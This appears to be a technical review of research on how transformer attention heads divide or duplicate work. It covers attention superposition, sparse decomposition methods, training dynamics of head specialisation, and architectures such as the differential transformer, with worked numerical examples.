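The gated attention block is a proposed remedy for this kind of sharing. It replaces a layer with one that has twice as many heads. The new layer learns to reproduce the original output, with a penalty whenever several heads pass information between the same two tokens. One four-head model had learned five skip-trigrams, four of them in one head each and the fifth across all four heads. In the replacement layer, each of the five needed only one head. The experiments used only toy models.

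Jermyn, Olah and Conerly returned to the question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) with a toy model that comes closer to superposition in the strict sense. They generated five random "true" heads, each with its own attention patterns and OV circuit, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. The model could blend the five attention patterns into two, and it had to blend the five OV circuits in the same proportions. If *m<sub>f</sub>* is the pair of numbers that gives true head *f*'s share in each of the two heads, the blended output is

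$$\sum_{f,\,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, A_f X W_g$$

where *X* holds the token vectors, *A<sub>f</sub>* is the attention pattern of true head *f* and *W<sub>g</sub>* is the OV circuit of true head *g*. The terms with *f* = *g* are the wanted ones. The others are errors, in which what one head should copy travels along another head's pattern. The five pairs of numbers are arrows in a plane, and five arrows can't all be perpendicular to one another, so some errors are unavoidable. The trained arrows formed a regular arrangement much like those that researchers had found for superposition in neurons. This happened mainly when the true OV circuits were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero.

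This model was given the five attention patterns and only had to add them up. A real head computes its pattern from one set of queries and keys through a softmax, so it can't combine patterns as freely.

### Features that mix heads

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported a search for attention superposition in a real 18-layer language model. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

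Their main tool, a multi-token transcoder, learns to imitate one layer with 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature works in three steps:

1. At each source token, it measures how strongly some property is present.
2. It moves these measurements to the destination along an attention pattern of its own.
3. At the destination, it writes a fixed vector in proportion to what arrives.

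The attention pattern in the second step is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's real heads:

$$P^{(f)}_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \lambda^{(f)}_h\, a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Each feature *f* has one fixed set of weights *λ*, some of which can be negative. In an additional pattern, every token attends only to itself, which lets features also imitate processing that stays at one position.

Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, it usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features. On inspection, its features also more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

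The result doesn't show whether heads divide the tokens among themselves, because mixing heads would give an advantage under several different arrangements. Suppose two heads both read "Mary" and copy the name. One feature that mixes heads can represent this, while the restricted version needs two features, one per head. The same is true if one head reads "Mary" and the other reads "John", since a single feature for names can mix the two heads. So a factor of two could come from heads that duplicate each other's reading or from heads that divide the tokens perfectly. Asking which head reads what becomes misleading only when heads cancel part of each other's output, as in the example of the name and the number.

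Some features seem to involve cancellation. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, but didn't know what these features were for. Other features relied on heads that do the same job, such as induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, so that "Harry" leads to "Potter" if the full name appeared before. The features for this behaviour drew mainly on the layer's known induction heads, often in nearly identical proportions, and differed in what they copied.

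Multi-token transcoders take the heads' attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the heads attend where they do, which is what the conjecture is about. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to decompose the QK circuits into matching pairs of query and key features. The decomposition relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features, and the attention patterns it reconstructed were still not very accurate.

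### Jobs that span two layers

A unit might also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few active features. They trained one on the value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and one on both together, choosing these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined.

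One would also expect half if nearly every active feature in one layer had a counterpart in the other. But the layers could have matching features without doing one job together. Heads compute value vectors from the source token's residual stream, and much of that stream's content at layer 4 is probably still there at layer 10. If both layers can copy the information that a token is a surname, a single feature can describe both sets of value vectors, whichever tokens the heads attend to.

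If a single job is spread over heads in different layers, an experimenter who examines only layer 4 could wrongly conclude that no head reads a needed token, when a head in layer 10 reads it for the same job.

### Thousands of narrow heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes another way to find units, in which the units have attention patterns of their own. The method replaces the 12 heads of each layer in Pythia-160M with about 6,000 narrow ones. Each narrow head can copy only a single direction, and only the 64 most active ones contribute at any destination. After training the narrow heads to reproduce the layer's output, the researchers worked out how much of each one came from each of the original heads, averaged over more than a million tokens:

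| Original heads needed to account for 90 per cent of a unit | Share of units |
| --- | --- |
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

According to the study's main text, about 25 per cent of units are spread over several heads. In the detailed count, about half are spread over at least two heads, and the 25 per cent figure fits only the units that need three or more.

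The other half of the units each come mainly from one head. Since there are far more units than heads, a typical head must contain many of them. Luger and colleagues explain that this alone doesn't imply superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, other neurons are needed to tell them apart. A head can write along many directions, so it can do several unrelated jobs and keep their outputs distinct without other heads. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the parts of years, the pieces of words and line breaks may work this way, though Luger and colleagues haven't established whether other heads share its jobs.

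The number of units also depends on how finely a method divides the work of attention. In both multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention, each unit can copy only one direction, so a single broad job is split into many units. The units in Pythia-160M include one for repeating "you", one for repeating "ve" and one for repeating last names, which could all be parts of a general ability to repeat earlier text. We therefore can't treat the proportion of units that span several heads as the proportion of jobs that do.

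The unit for "you", for example, comes almost equally from two induction heads, heads 0 and 7 of layer 5. Over induction in general, head 0 has more than six times the effect of head 7, so ranking heads by their overall importance would hide how evenly they share this word. The simplest explanation is that the two heads duplicate each other, both reading the same "you" and copying it.

Another result limits how much the heads can duplicate each other. The narrow heads share queries and keys in groups of 64, which leaves 96 separate QK circuits per layer. When the researchers used fewer QK circuits than the original 12 heads, the reconstruction became much worse. If several of those heads had always attended to the same tokens with the same weights, fewer than 12 circuits should have been enough. The heads' attention patterns therefore differ in ways that affect the layer's output, although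 the heads could still attend to the same most important tokens.

### What would confirm that a job spans several heads?

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some units were spread over several heads, but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This is compatible with Anthropic's earlier update, which shares an author with their work, because the two used different standards. The update relied on an average advantage over many features, while Luger and colleagues wanted a specific behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

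Heads that cooperate on a complex task don't meet this standard if each head is understandable alone. Luger and colleagues exclude the heads that track line length in Claude Haiku 3.5 for this reason. Two induction heads that both copy "you" wouldn't count either. Luger and colleagues would also accept a subtler kind of example, in which a behaviour is hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each appear to do something else when strongly active.

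Luger and colleagues' tool, HeadVis, displays a head's attention on many texts and breaks down the score between one destination and one source into pairs of features. But a preference order is visible only when one compares several sources, so they could easily have missed a real head that has one. They say they don't know how often heads work this way.

### Can a model manage without the spreading?

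If several heads share a job because the job needs them, then a model forced to use fewer connections should get worse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training two language models with a gate on every link between a source token and a destination token. The training closed as many gates as possible while holding the prediction loss close to its original value:

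| Model | Text length | Original loss | Target loss with gates | Links still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

For GPT-2, this leaves very few links. A destination in a 64-token text has about 32 possible sources on average, so all 12 heads of a layer together keep roughly one link per destination. With an average that low, most destinations can't be reading several tokens in the same layer, yet the loss hardly rises. In OLMo-7B, which has 32 heads per layer and was run on longer texts, the same calculation gives about 36 links per destination in each layer, enough for the heads to divide many tokens among themselves or to read many of the same ones.

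Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer on particular tasks. The sparse models needed as few as a quarter of the heads that the original models needed. On a task of copying a string of letters, the remaining heads in GPT-2 showed the pattern typical of induction heads.

Ordinary training seems to spread jobs over more heads than necessary, probably because it doesn't reward using fewer. The extra heads weren't necessarily duplicates, though. Some may have been the only ones reading a needed token, and the remaining heads could have learned to read it during the additional training. The experiment shows how few heads a model needs, but the original model may have used its heads quite differently.

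### Units that all the heads share

Multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention both build a substitute for the layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead decomposes the weights of the original model, a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, and looks for components such that only a few matter on any given input. It should be possible to remove the rest in any combination, even one picked by an adversary, without changing the output.

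A component of the query matrix responds to one direction in the residual stream and contributes to the queries of every head in the layer. Key components work the same way. Apart from the usual scaling, the score that head *h* gives source *j* from destination *i* is then

$$\text{score}^{(h)}_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot r_c)\; g^{(h)}_{cc'}(i-j)\; (x_j \cdot s_{c'})$$

where *r<sub>c</sub>* is the direction that query component *c* responds to and *s<sub>c′</sub>* is the direction for key component *c′*. These directions are the same for all heads. Only *g* differs from head to head, and it also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

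In the second of the four layers, one query component was active on 97 per cent of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component had no distinguishable effect on this attention. So attention to recent tokens, which researchers usually attribute to a single "previous token head", depends on a query component that several heads share.

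This is the best causal evidence that an attention behaviour is spread over several heads in a language model, but it is less surprising than it sounds. A component that is active almost all the time acts much like a constant, and any head that prefers recent tokens can do so with a constant query. The evidence also doesn't meet the standard that Luger and colleagues set, because one can see each of these heads attending to recent tokens without looking at the others. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to reserve "superposition" for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, which they say might not happen in general.

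The heads that read recent tokens in this model mostly seem to copy different information from them. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read from, which overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. They regard this as weak evidence that the heads together extract more from a token than one head could. If so, the heads read the same token and divide the information in it among themselves.

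### Shared units and divided tokens

It is tempting to conclude that if every head uses the same units, the heads can't be dividing the tokens. But the formula above allows them to, because the same pair of components can raise a token's score in one head and lower it in another. Greenspan and Wynroe's reversed orders could come from just two shared components. One would respond to all the signal tokens and raise their scores in both heads. The other would rank the signal tokens, and its contribution would have opposite signs in the two heads:

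| Token | Shared "signal" part | Shared "ranking" part | Head 1 (sum) | Head 2 (difference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 20 | −2.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 20 | −7.5 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head 1 ranks the tokens 2, 3, 4, 1 and head 2 ranks them in the reverse order, 1, 4, 3, 2, as in the trained model. Neighbouring scores differ by 5, so when two different signal tokens are present, each head reads almost only the one it ranks higher. Removing the "signal" part would disrupt both heads at once, as removing the query component did in the trained model, even though the heads never read the same token when the two signal tokens differ.

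The real model contains something a little like this. The query component that is nearly always active also interacts with a key component for punctuation, line breaks and common linking words. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this pair operates at different distances in different heads. Two heads attend to such tokens a few places back, one attends to them only when they are very recent, and another can attend to them many places back. In a text with several commas and full stops, the heads would tend to read different ones. This division would follow a fixed rule about distance. No one has counted how often the heads together attend to all the punctuation that a prediction needs, for instance to close a bracket.

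So evidence that jobs span heads doesn't by itself count against division by head. Stronger evidence against it comes from cases where the shared unit makes several heads read the same token, as with the unit for "you" and the attention to recent tokens.

### Do the finer units divide the tokens?

The other way to save the conjecture is to say that units smaller than heads divide the tokens, and that looking at whole heads shows this division only partly. There is good reason to think such units exist. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) separates the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and attention scores are high when the query and key match within these parts. A head that looks for two different things this way could be reading one needed token for each.

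There is much less evidence that the units share out the needed tokens. One informative case is the arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B that *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* examines. For the prompt "36 + 62 =", six units bring the two numbers to the final position:

| Layer | Number read | What the three units respond to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 62 | Ends in 2; between 55 and 99; between 38 and 63 |
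| 16 | 36 | Between 27 and 43; ends in 4, 5 or 6; ends in 6, 7 or 8 |

Together, the units identify each number exactly, since only 62 fits all three conditions in the first row and only 36 fits those in the second. But the three units within each layer all read the same number and divide up the information about it, while the two numbers are read in different layers. Here the finer units look much like the heads in the circuit studies, where heads in the same layer also read the same token.

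The methods for finding units also make it hard to test whether the units avoid duplication. All of them reward explanations in which few units are active at once. If two heads read the same token and copy the same thing, such a method will tend to merge them into one unit, which hides the duplication. A finding that units rarely duplicate each other could therefore come from the method instead of the model. It is also hard to test whether the units divide the tokens so that each needed one is read. With 64 active units at each destination in Pythia-160M, or 128 in Llama, most of the needed tokens would have a unit reading them by chance alone, and the units also have to reproduce whatever the original heads copied.

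## Does training push heads apart, and does pushing them further help?

If the heads of a layer divide the needed tokens, they must have learned to do so in training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose both numbers in the earlier example, "seven five sum", are random digits from 0 to 9. A model whose first head reads only "seven" faces ten equally likely sums, so it can give the right one a probability of a tenth, which is a loss of 2.30. The loss stays at 2.30 if a second head also reads "seven", but it can fall to zero if that head reads "five" instead.

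A duplicate head can still help when the first copy is weak. Suppose a head already reads each of the two numbers, and the right answer scores 2 points higher than the only other likely answer. The right answer then has a probability of 88 per cent, and the loss is 0.13. Another head that doubled the difference in scores would cut the loss to 0.02. That gain is about a twentieth of the gain from reading a number that no head had been reading.

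Even so, the loss does not penalize duplication once every needed token is read by at least one head. Training may also fail to separate heads when separation would help. Two heads that start out identical receive identical updates and stay identical, so separation depends on small random differences at the start. In the counting model described earlier, about half of the heads learned the same complete solution.

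### Heads that separate one after another

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a model simple enough for them to derive how training unfolds. Each input is a row of tokens made of random numbers, and one token, at a random place, also carries a signal. The model has to output that token. Each head scores the tokens with a single learned vector, and the output is the plain average of what the heads read. There are no OV circuits, so a head can affect the answer only through where it attends. When the vectors are long, the average error comes to

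$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j}\left(r_j - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)}_j\right)^2\right]$$

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for the relevant token and 0 for the others.

In the simplest case, the signal comes in two opposite versions, and a head that scores one version high scores the other low. Suppose there are five tokens and two heads, and each head puts all its weight on the relevant token if that token carries the version the head scores high, and otherwise spreads its weight evenly over the other four. If both heads score the same version high, the error is 0 half the time and 1.25 the other half, averaging 0.625. If they score opposite versions high, one head always puts its weight on the relevant token, and the error is always about 0.31, half the average in the first case.

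Training reaches this arrangement in two phases. Sagitova and colleagues studied signals with one part that is always the same and another that flips at random. All the heads first align with the constant part, and later separate along the part that flips. In a simulation with two heads and vectors of 10,000 numbers, separating took roughly ten times as long as starting to learn the constant part. When a signal has several varying parts, the heads separate along the strongest first and the weakest last. With two such parts and four heads, each head ends up with one of the four combinations. If too many heads go to one side early on, some later switch.

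The error of 0.31 in the example comes from the head that finds nothing. Its weights must still sum to one, so it adds irrelevant tokens to the average. If half the heads look for each version, the error stays at 0.31 however many heads there are. Sagitova and colleagues proved that ordinary attention can't bring the error to zero when a signal and its opposite both occur. Giving each head a fixed output strength doesn't solve the problem, because the head that should contribute nothing changes from one input to the next.

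Their remedy is to make the heads share one budget of attention. If *s* is a head's score for a token and *b* is a learned constant for each head, the weights become

$$a^{(h)}_{j} = \frac{\exp\left(s^{(h)}_j + b_h\right)}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g}\sum_{m}\exp\left(s^{(g)}_m + b_g\right)}$$

When heads share a budget of attention weight, a head with a very high score takes weight away from all the others. With this change, the model reached the lowest possible error once it had at least as many heads as there were kinds of signal. On images of handwritten digits, heads with ordinary attention each learned a mixture of digits, while heads with a shared budget learned distinct digits. Attention sinks already give real language models a partial remedy.

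This model explains how heads can separate, but they divide kinds of signal among themselves, not several relevant tokens in the same sequence. Each sequence has only one relevant token, and ideally every head would read it, since only then would the error be zero. The heads specialise because no single head can recognise that token in all its forms.

### Heads that differ without being useful

In a follow-up, *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied how much data specialisation requires. They trained small BERT models from scratch on fixed datasets of different sizes, then measured how often a head's strongest attention linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically, such as a subject to its verb. The best head's score rose sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes, where the prediction error also changed abruptly.

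In the solvable model, heads pick up the varying parts of the signal only once the amount of data passes certain thresholds. When those parts differ in strength, heads pick up the strongest with the least data and need more for each weaker one. The calculation rests on an assumption from statistical physics that nobody has proved for this model, though simulations agree with its results.

With little data and only a weak penalty on large weights, the heads differ from each other before they have learned anything useful, because each fits different chance patterns in the training examples. Catteau and colleagues conclude that distinct attention patterns alone don't show that the heads have specialised in a way that helps on new data. Any measurement of overlap between heads needs the same caution, since two heads that rarely attend to the same token may be dividing the needed tokens between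 them, or one may be attending to something irrelevant.

### Learning several tasks from examples

Heads also separate in a model that learns from examples in its context. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer model that receives pairs of inputs and outputs, then predicts the output for a new input. Each pair combines several independent tasks. Each task uses a different linear rule to map its own group of input numbers to its own group of output numbers, and the rules change with every context.

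They proved that training goes through three phases when there are more heads than tasks:

1. The loss falls slowly while each head develops a slight preference for one task.
2. Each head quickly settles on a single task and the loss drops suddenly.
3. The weights converge, with one head supplying nearly all of the output for each task.

When there are as many heads as tasks, the error of the best possible single head is the multi-head model's error multiplied by the number of heads. This is a stronger case for separate heads than the pair puzzle, where one wide head could do everything. But the proof assumes that the heads' weights already line up with the tasks when training starts, and these initial weights determine which head gets which task.

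Here the heads divide up the tasks, but again not the tokens. Every example contains information about every task, so all the heads use the same examples, though they can weight them differently. A head that handles the first task gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new input in the numbers that matter for that task.

Sagitova and colleagues point out that in this setting the harmful effect of redundant heads disappears in the limit of large models and long contexts, but it persists in the single-token model. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues let training adjust what each head writes, so it can reduce a surplus head's contribution, whereas the single-token model averages all heads equally.

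In real language models, some redundant heads seem close to harmless and a few may add noise. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant heads from three trained models preserved language modelling performance, and in several cases improved it. Performance was measured on the same benchmark used to identify the redundant heads, which makes an improvement there less surprising. The heads did have some effect, since the models reproduced memorised passages 44 to 94 per cent less often without them.

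### Differentiation in a small language model

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the heads of a language model throughout training. The model had two attention layers and no multi-layer perceptrons, and it was trained on varied text. For each head, they estimated how much information it takes to specify the head's weights. To do this, they made small random changes to those weights and measured how much the loss rose on average. If many different settings of the weights work about as well, the loss rises little and the head counts as simple.

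The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. Heads that ended up with similar functions had similarly shaped curves, so automatically sorting the curves also sorted the heads into previous-token heads, induction heads and other types. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule such as induction ended with low values, while heads that memorised many common word sequences ended with high ones. Wang and colleagues trust the order of these estimates more than their exact size.

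The two induction heads are the most relevant case because they do the same job. Their final values were nearly identical on ordinary text, but one head's was clearly higher on computer code. Disabling that head did the most damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which suggests that it had partly specialised in code. So training can separate even heads that do the same job. But Wang and colleagues found this difference between kinds of text, and heads that specialise in different kinds of text may still read the same tokens within a single text.

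### Penalising heads for attending alike

If the ordinary loss doesn't forbid duplication, one can add a term that does. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, tried three such penalties in translation models, one for heads whose value vectors point in similar directions, one for heads that attend to the same positions and one for heads with similar outputs. Their main comparison used a model with eight heads per layer and a width of 512, trained on 20 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. They applied the penalties to the part that reads the original sentence:

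| Penalty on similar | BLEU score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 24.13 |
| Attended positions | 24.42 |
| Value vectors | 24.64 |
| Outputs | 24.78 |
| All three | 24.60 |

Pushing heads to attend to different positions helped least. Li and colleagues also calculated how much the heads of the ordinary model differed in the positions they attended to, and got 0.007 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They took this to mean that almost all the heads attend to the same positions, and suggested that attending to different positions may not be the main strength of having several heads.

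The formula doesn't support so strong a reading. The penalty on shared positions is

$$\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{g=1}^{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i,j} a^{(g)}_{ij}\,a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

and the disagreement score is e to the power of minus this sum. The sum runs over all the words of a sentence, so longer sentences get lower scores. It also compares each head with itself. Take a sentence of 25 tokens and eight heads that each put all their weight on a different one. They divide the tokens perfectly, but their score is only 0.04. Eight heads that all read the same single token would score about 10<sup>−11</sup>. The measured 0.007 is much nearer to the first case, although less sharply focused heads could also produce it with a good deal of overlap.

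The penalty has the same flaw. Eight identical heads that spread their attention evenly over all 25 tokens would incur less than a third of the penalty of the eight heads that divide the tokens perfectly. The model can therefore lower the penalty by spreading its attention more evenly, so the small gain of 0.29 points doesn't show how much a real division of tokens would help.

### Subtracting one attention pattern from another

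*Differential Transformer* (2024) describes a more influential redesign, whose purpose is to reduce attention to irrelevant text. Each head computes two attention patterns from separate queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other:

$$a_{ij} = a^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{ij}$$

The model learns *λ*, and both patterns use the same values. Whatever the patterns share tends to cancel, as the number did in the earlier example of two heads with opposite OV circuits. The design has half as many heads as an ordinary model to keep the total size the same.

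The redesign lowered the loss at every size tested, from 830 million to 13 billion parameters. According to the fitted curves, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matched the loss of an ordinary one with 11 billion. A 3-billion-parameter version was also better at finding facts in a 4,000-token text. With six planted facts and a question about two of them, it was 85 per cent accurate, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary model.

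Tests with 1.4 billion parameters separate the subtraction from the other changes:

| Design | Heads | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 16 | 3.087 |
| Ordinary, with heads twice as wide | 8 | 3.088 |
| The same, with each head's output normalised | 8 | 3.086 |
| Differential | 8 | 3.062 |
| Differential, without normalisation | 8 | 3.122 |

Neither having fewer heads nor normalising their outputs accounts for the improvement of 0.025, which lowers perplexity by about 2.5 per cent. But without the normalisation, training with the subtraction became unstable and the model ended up worse than an ordinary one.

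The differential model's improvement may come from heads that overlap less. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own versions with about 400 million parameters and found that different heads' attention patterns were much less alike in the differential model. An ordinary model with half as many heads, each twice as wide, did not show this reduction, so it isn't a side effect of having fewer heads. The differential model's heads also contributed more evenly to its predictions.

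However, patterns can become less similar even if the heads read the same needed tokens as before. Suppose two heads each put 0.6 of their weight on a sink and 0.4 on a token of their own. The cosine similarity of their patterns, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with nothing in common, is 0.69. If each head subtracts the 0.6 on the sink, the similarity falls to zero, though each head still reads its own token. Kong and colleagues found that the two patterns inside a head are very similar on unimportant tokens and much less similar on the most attended 5 per cent. Much of what the subtraction cancels is therefore probably the shared attention to sinks and other unimportant tokens that inflates overlap in ordinary models.

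Kong and colleagues offer two other explanations for the gain. A differential head can give a token negative weight, which lets it count a wrong name against an answer instead of ignoring it. Training also runs more smoothly, and this advantage largely disappears if *λ* is fixed. They don't measure how much each of the three explanations contributes.

In their own comparison, average accuracy on eleven benchmarks rose only from 42.4 to 42.9 per cent, with a gain of 5 points on one benchmark and a loss of 6.5 on another. *Integral Transformer* (2025) reports an average gain of 0.7 per cent on eight benchmarks for the differential design at 125 million parameters, and 1.4 per cent for a different way of cancelling noise.

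Kong and colleagues also adapted existing models by training them to subtract, in half of the heads, a learned transformation of the head's output. This made the heads' outputs less alike. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy rose from 60.2 to 64.2 per cent, compared with 61.5 after ordinary further training on the same text. But nine tenths of the rise came from two of the eleven benchmarks. On one of them, the score rose from 37.5 to 63.5 per cent, while several other models in the comparison scored exactly 36.5. Since 36.5 and 63.5 add up to 100, the adapted model may have given one answer to every yes-or-no question and the other models the opposite answer.

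### Letting heads combine what they find

Heads that read different tokens are of limited use if the model can't connect what they found. To answer "Where did Alice see the rabbit?", one head can look for "Alice" and another for "rabbit". In an ordinary layer, neither head can use the other's result to find the sentence that mentions both. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, changed this in two ways. Each attention score can depend on the scores of neighbouring tokens, and heads work in pairs that mix their attention weights:

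$$a^{(1)}_{\text{new}} = w_{11}\,a^{(1)} + w_{12}\,a^{(2)}, \qquad a^{(2)}_{\text{new}} = w_{21}\,a^{(1)} + w_{22}\,a^{(2)}$$

The models had 880 million parameters and were trained on 105 billion tokens. Perplexity was 11.25 for the ordinary model, 11.14 for the differential model and 11.09 for the proposed model, which is 1.4 per cent below the ordinary model. Without the mixing between heads, the proposed model's perplexity was 11.23, so most of the gain depends on the mixing.

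It is less clear that the mixing helps because the heads have found different words. Golovneva and colleagues show that adding up attention weights in this way has the same effect as keeping each original pattern and giving it a wider OV circuit, so that it can copy more. Mixing the scores before the softmax would better favour places that match both heads' searches, because adding two scores there multiplies their effects. The researchers tried this too, and perplexity was practically the same, at 11.10. The trained pairs commonly subtracted one head's weights from the other's, which is close to what a differential head does.

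In a test with blocks of letters, the model had to find the one block that contained two given letters. Ordinary models often failed, while the new design made almost no errors. The version tested had no mixing between heads, so its success came from combining neighbouring tokens within a head, and the test doesn't show whether mixing between heads helps.

Several newer designs also connect heads instead of forcing them apart. *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) adds small shared modules that let heads exchange features, and is designed to keep the heads different. *Interleaved Head Attention* (2026) builds extra queries, keys and values for each head by mixing those of all the heads, which gives each head several attention patterns. It then matters less whether separate heads divide the tokens.

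### What would a gain prove?

If ordinary training already divided the needed tokens as well as is useful, pushing heads further apart shouldn't help, so the gains fit the idea that ordinary training leaves the division incomplete. They fit other explanations equally well, because the penalty on positions also rewards blurred attention, differential heads can use negative weights, and mixing pairs of heads widens their OV circuits. Ablations rule out some alternatives, such as the number of heads, but none changes only which needed tokens the heads read.

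If better division causes the gain, the gain should be largest for predictions that depend on several tokens at once and close to zero for those that depend on one. This pattern could distinguish it from the other explanations. The nearest available breakdown is for the differential model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its loss fell from 0.898 to 0.880 on tokens that complete a sequence seen earlier in the text, and from 3.272 to 3.247 on all others. This breakdown sorts predictions by whether the model can copy the answer, not by how many tokens it needs. A direct test would first count the tokens each prediction needs, then penalise only pairs of different heads that read the same needed token while another needed token goes unread.
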